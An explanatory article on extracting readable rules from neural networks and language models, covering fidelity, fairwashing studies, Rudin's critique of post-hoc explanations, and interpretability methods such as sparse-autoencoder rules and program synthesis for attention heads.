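Anyone who can query the network can find the mistake by changing one feature at a time, because the output always changes with the ethnic group and never with the address. Invented cases also expose it if the extractor draws the two features independently, as TREPAN does. This produces unusual combinations of address and ethnic group, and the address rule's fidelity falls to 50%. CReEPy invents no cases, so its only evidence of the mistake is the 20 exceptions.

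This can happen without intent to deceive. Once a decision tree has split on one of two nearly equivalent features, splitting on the other barely improves the fit. Only one therefore appears in the rules, and a few cases can determine which one.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the opposite mistake, in which a surrogate uses race and the model may not. COMPAS is a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear surrogate that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear surrogate can depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries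 of predictions" rather than "explanations", and the first name would also be better for most box rules.

### Rules that misled law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether faithful rules can make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, with 37 features each. First they asked 47 law students which features a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and include previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

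Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse. It used race and gender and ignored the other two. This "black box" was really a readable rule set, so they could show it directly to some of the participants. They also extracted three rule sets from it and controlled which features each one contained. Each of 41 students saw one version and answered whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

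| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Extracted rules | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Extracted rules | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Extracted rules | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is one person, but the gap between 10% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. All of them had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it had little effect. Fidelity was nearly the same for all three rule sets, so it didn't distinguish them.

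Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved when a misleading rule set of this kind has to exist. Let e be the share of cases on which the best unrestricted rule set disagrees with the model. Let r be the disagreement between the model and the best substitute, readable or not, that avoids the prohibited features. Finally, let a be the extra error from avoiding those features in rules that describe the substitute. Then some rule set without the prohibited features disagrees with the original model on at most this share of cases:

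e + 2r + a

In the river example, e is 0, r is 2% and a is 0, so the limit is 4%. The address rule is below this limit, at 2%. In general, r is small when the permitted features reveal the prohibited ones.

Researchers call the deliberate use of such explanations "fairwashing". *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that many surrogates can be about equally faithful but differ in how fair they look, so a company can pick the one it likes. One proposed check measures how much apparent fairness varies among equally faithful surrogates. Another compares fidelity across groups of people, but it would find nothing in the river example, where the address rule is right for 98% of each group. According to the same paper, no check can rule out fairwashing in general.

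Accurate information can mislead people even without a surrogate. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. They showed its predictions to 83 people in three groups, with different amounts of extra material, such as accuracy figures, histograms and profiles of similar candidates. The material was correct but did not reveal how the model worked. The group that saw the most material agreed with the model on 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the others, and reported significantly more trust in it than the group that saw the least. Nobody gave a fully correct account of the model.

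This experiment counts in favour of rule extraction, because a single line, "IF Black AND male THEN fail, otherwise pass", describes the model completely.

The bail study also suggests this. Six other law students could ask for rules broken down by features they chose, such as race or gender, and only one trusted the model. Rules seem safer when the reader, rather than the model's owner, chooses which features they mention.

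### Rudin's objection

Rudin's main objection is that rules that match the network closely enough to trust should replace it, while rules that don't are wrong about it in places the reader can't identify. Rules with 90% fidelity give a wrong account of one decision in ten. Maintainers also have two models to debug instead of one.

The objection is strongest when combined with another of Rudin's claims, that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones on tables with meaningful features, the kind of data box extractors are designed for. If so, replacing the network with a simple model loses little or no accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but according to Rudin it predicts new arrests no better than three rules about age and past crimes.

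Rudin overstates one point, because anyone who still has the network can run it on the case in question and compare its output with that of the rules, which makes wrong outputs easy to catch. This check doesn't detect when the rules give the right output for the wrong reason, as they do for the 980 applicants in the river example.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that many scientific models are useful even though they are strictly false, and that a surrogate can be useful in the same way if people know its limits. That is fair. Engineers, for example, know at what pressures the ideal gas law stops working. The equivalent for box rules would be a separate fidelity figure for each box, but comparisons of box extractors mostly give one figure for the whole list.

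Oh and Jin also warn scientists that rules that explain the network may not explain the world. Neither accuracy nor fidelity measures whether the model works the way the world does. For example, a network could predict rain perfectly from the number of open umbrellas, but a perfectly faithful rule about umbrellas would not explain why it rains. Oh and Jin accept such rules only as hypotheses, which need support from theory or experiments.

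### The same extractor without the network

In their 2022 paper, Sabbatini and Calegari ran an experiment that puts Rudin's dilemma to the test. They used GridREx twice on each of the six StairwAI data sets, first on a black box's predictions and then directly on the recorded values. These are the mean absolute errors against the recorded values:

| Data set (features) | Black box | Rules from the black box | Rules from the data |
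|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5) | 0.4 | 1.4 (3 rules) | 1.5 (3 rules) |
| 2 (1) | 4.3 | 5.0 (5 rules) | 4.6 (5 rules) |
| 3 (1) | 8.3 | 11.3 (5 rules) | 11.4 (5 rules) |
| 4 (5) | 1.5 | 22.1 (4 rules) | 21.8 (5 rules) |
| 5 (1) | 3.8 | 4.7 (5 rules) | 3.9 (5 rules) |
| 6 (1) | 0.8 | 1.0 (5 rules) | 1.9 (5 rules) |

The rules extracted directly from the data have a lower error than those extracted from the black box on three data sets and a higher error on the other three. The black box clearly improved the rules only on the sixth data set. Sabbatini and Calegari recommend running GridREx directly on the data where possible, which saves the work of training and tuning a black box.

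On the second and fifth data sets, the rules from the data predict nearly as well as the black box, so Rudin's advice to drop it makes sense. On the fourth, those rules have more than 14 times the black box's error and can't replace it. The extracted rules can't explain it either, since they miss its predictions by 21.9 on average. The dilemma leaves out middle cases like the third data set, where the rules follow the black box fairly closely, with an R² of 0.97, but predict noticeably worse. Someone could reasonably keep the black box for predictions and use the rules as a rough picture of it.

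### When the network is still useful

The StairwAI tables have many rows and few features, so most boxes contain plenty of cases. The network's ability to label invented cases matters more when data are sparse. Sabbatini and Calegari therefore recommend induction only for dense data, though their table includes no sparse data set.

The TREPAN results fit this explanation, since TREPAN's advantage over C4.5 was greatest on the smallest data set and least on the largest, though four data sets are not much evidence. But this benefit doesn't really answer Rudin, because if the network helps to produce a better set of readable rules, you can still drop the network afterwards.

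The better reply is that Rudin's advice is for people choosing a model, but an auditor or a court may have to examine one that a company already uses and refuses to replace. Rudin sees the profits from proprietary models as a major obstacle to readable ones. An auditor needs a description of the existing model, including its faults, and a better model would not provide that.

Misleading rules can do the most harm in audits, because the model's owner has a motive to choose them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations without inspecting the model. Auditors should therefore extract the rules themselves, include protected features such as race, and query pairs of cases that differ in only one feature. With access to the weights, they can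 also certify the network's output for every input in a box.

### Images and text

The main tests of box extractors used between 1 and 14 features, whereas a small photograph of 48 × 48 pixels has 2,304 features. One round of GridEx with two slices per pixel would create 2²³⁰⁴ boxes. Keeping only the occupied boxes could leave as many boxes as there are training images, which would not be a summary. Conditions on single pixels are also fragile, because shifting a photograph slightly to the left can change most of the pixel values without changing what it shows.

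Text poses a different problem, because the relation between words is often what matters. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks whose "attention heads" determine how much information passes to each token from the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one well-known type, the induction head. Its rule is that if the current token has appeared before, the next token is probably the one that followed it last time. After "A B C … A B", it raises the probability of C.

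That rule can be stated in one sentence and works for every token. Rules that can only check for particular tokens in particular positions would need a separate version for every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion rules for each pair of positions.

### Rules over a language model's features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extract rules from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Instead of raw tokens or neurons, their rules use features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, and ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as Canadian cities. There are three kinds of rule:

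- A skip-gram rule raises an output when one feature follows another. A Canadian city and later the word "speaks" make "English" more likely.
- An absence rule lowers it. "Montreal" and later "speaks" make "English" less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often a word appears.

The method is decompositional. It uses the weights to compute how strongly one feature attracts attention from another and whether it then raises or lowers the output. Most of the features studied could be described well with about 100 skip-gram rules, though the fit was worse in later layers. Absence rules were common even in the first layer. For instance, one feature responds to the end of a web address unless the word "twitter" appears earlier. People who look only at texts that activate the feature would easily miss that exception.

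The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most with 100 that didn't activate it at all. The descriptions are also very long. At 100 rules per feature, describing just the 100 features sampled from each of the model's 144 attention heads would take 1.44 million rules.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe whole attention heads with short Python programs. They show a language model examples of where a head directs its attention, and the model writes a program to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. They score each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

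overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Here A is the head's attention to a token and Â is the program's. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, and a program gives all of its attention to the first, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best programs had an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix lists 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.

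Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs. They could replace 30–40% of the heads without much loss on question-answering tests. However, simply deleting the heads gave almost the same scores until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Much of the result is therefore only weak evidence that the programs describe the heads correctly, because those heads weren't needed for these tests. The programs did have a clear advantage over deletion once the replacements reached more important heads.

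*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) connects rules to single neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method fixes a neuron's activation at a baseline value, checks which arithmetic answers change, and learns a rule that predicts when this happens. A condition in the rule might be "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". The second condition is an interval, as in a box rule, but over a concept instead of a raw input.

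Disabling all the identified neurons turned at least 97.6% of the eligible correct arithmetic answers into wrong ones. Because this test changes the network, it gives better evidence about causes than matching outputs does. But across arithmetic and one other task, only 399 of the 1,749 neurons had rules that predicted their effects well (a correlation of at least 0.70 on new cases). The rules also describe only when a neuron matters, not how the model does the sum.

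The clearest success is on much simpler networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers short programs from transformers that each learned a single artificial task. The programs are written in RASP, a small programming language with operations modelled on those of a transformer. Many of the networks that also worked on longer inputs implemented simple RASP programs. Whether language models contain similar programs is still unknown.

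### The same problem inside the network

Even methods that look inside a network can get the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Researchers often replace part of a network with something easier to understand, such as a transcoder, which imitates a layer using sparse features. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that the replacement may compute the same outputs by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list.

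*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical network whose workings are known to show that a simplified copy can match a network's outputs without following its steps. If a network computes X from A and B, and then Y from X and C, a cross-layer transcoder can skip X and compute Y directly from A, B and C. Its outputs match the network's, but it doesn't reveal that the network computes X. Simplified copies can also fail on new inputs. Friedman and colleagues (2023) found that simplified versions of code models were less faithful on programming languages the models hadn't seen.

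Rudin's alternative would be to build language models that are readable from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one attempt, in which training sets most of a transformer's weights to zero. The model then performs each task with far fewer connections, which researchers can trace. It also performs worse, though larger sparse models recover some of the lost performance. Such models are hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training them takes far more computation than usual. Large language models therefore do not yet have a readable replacement.
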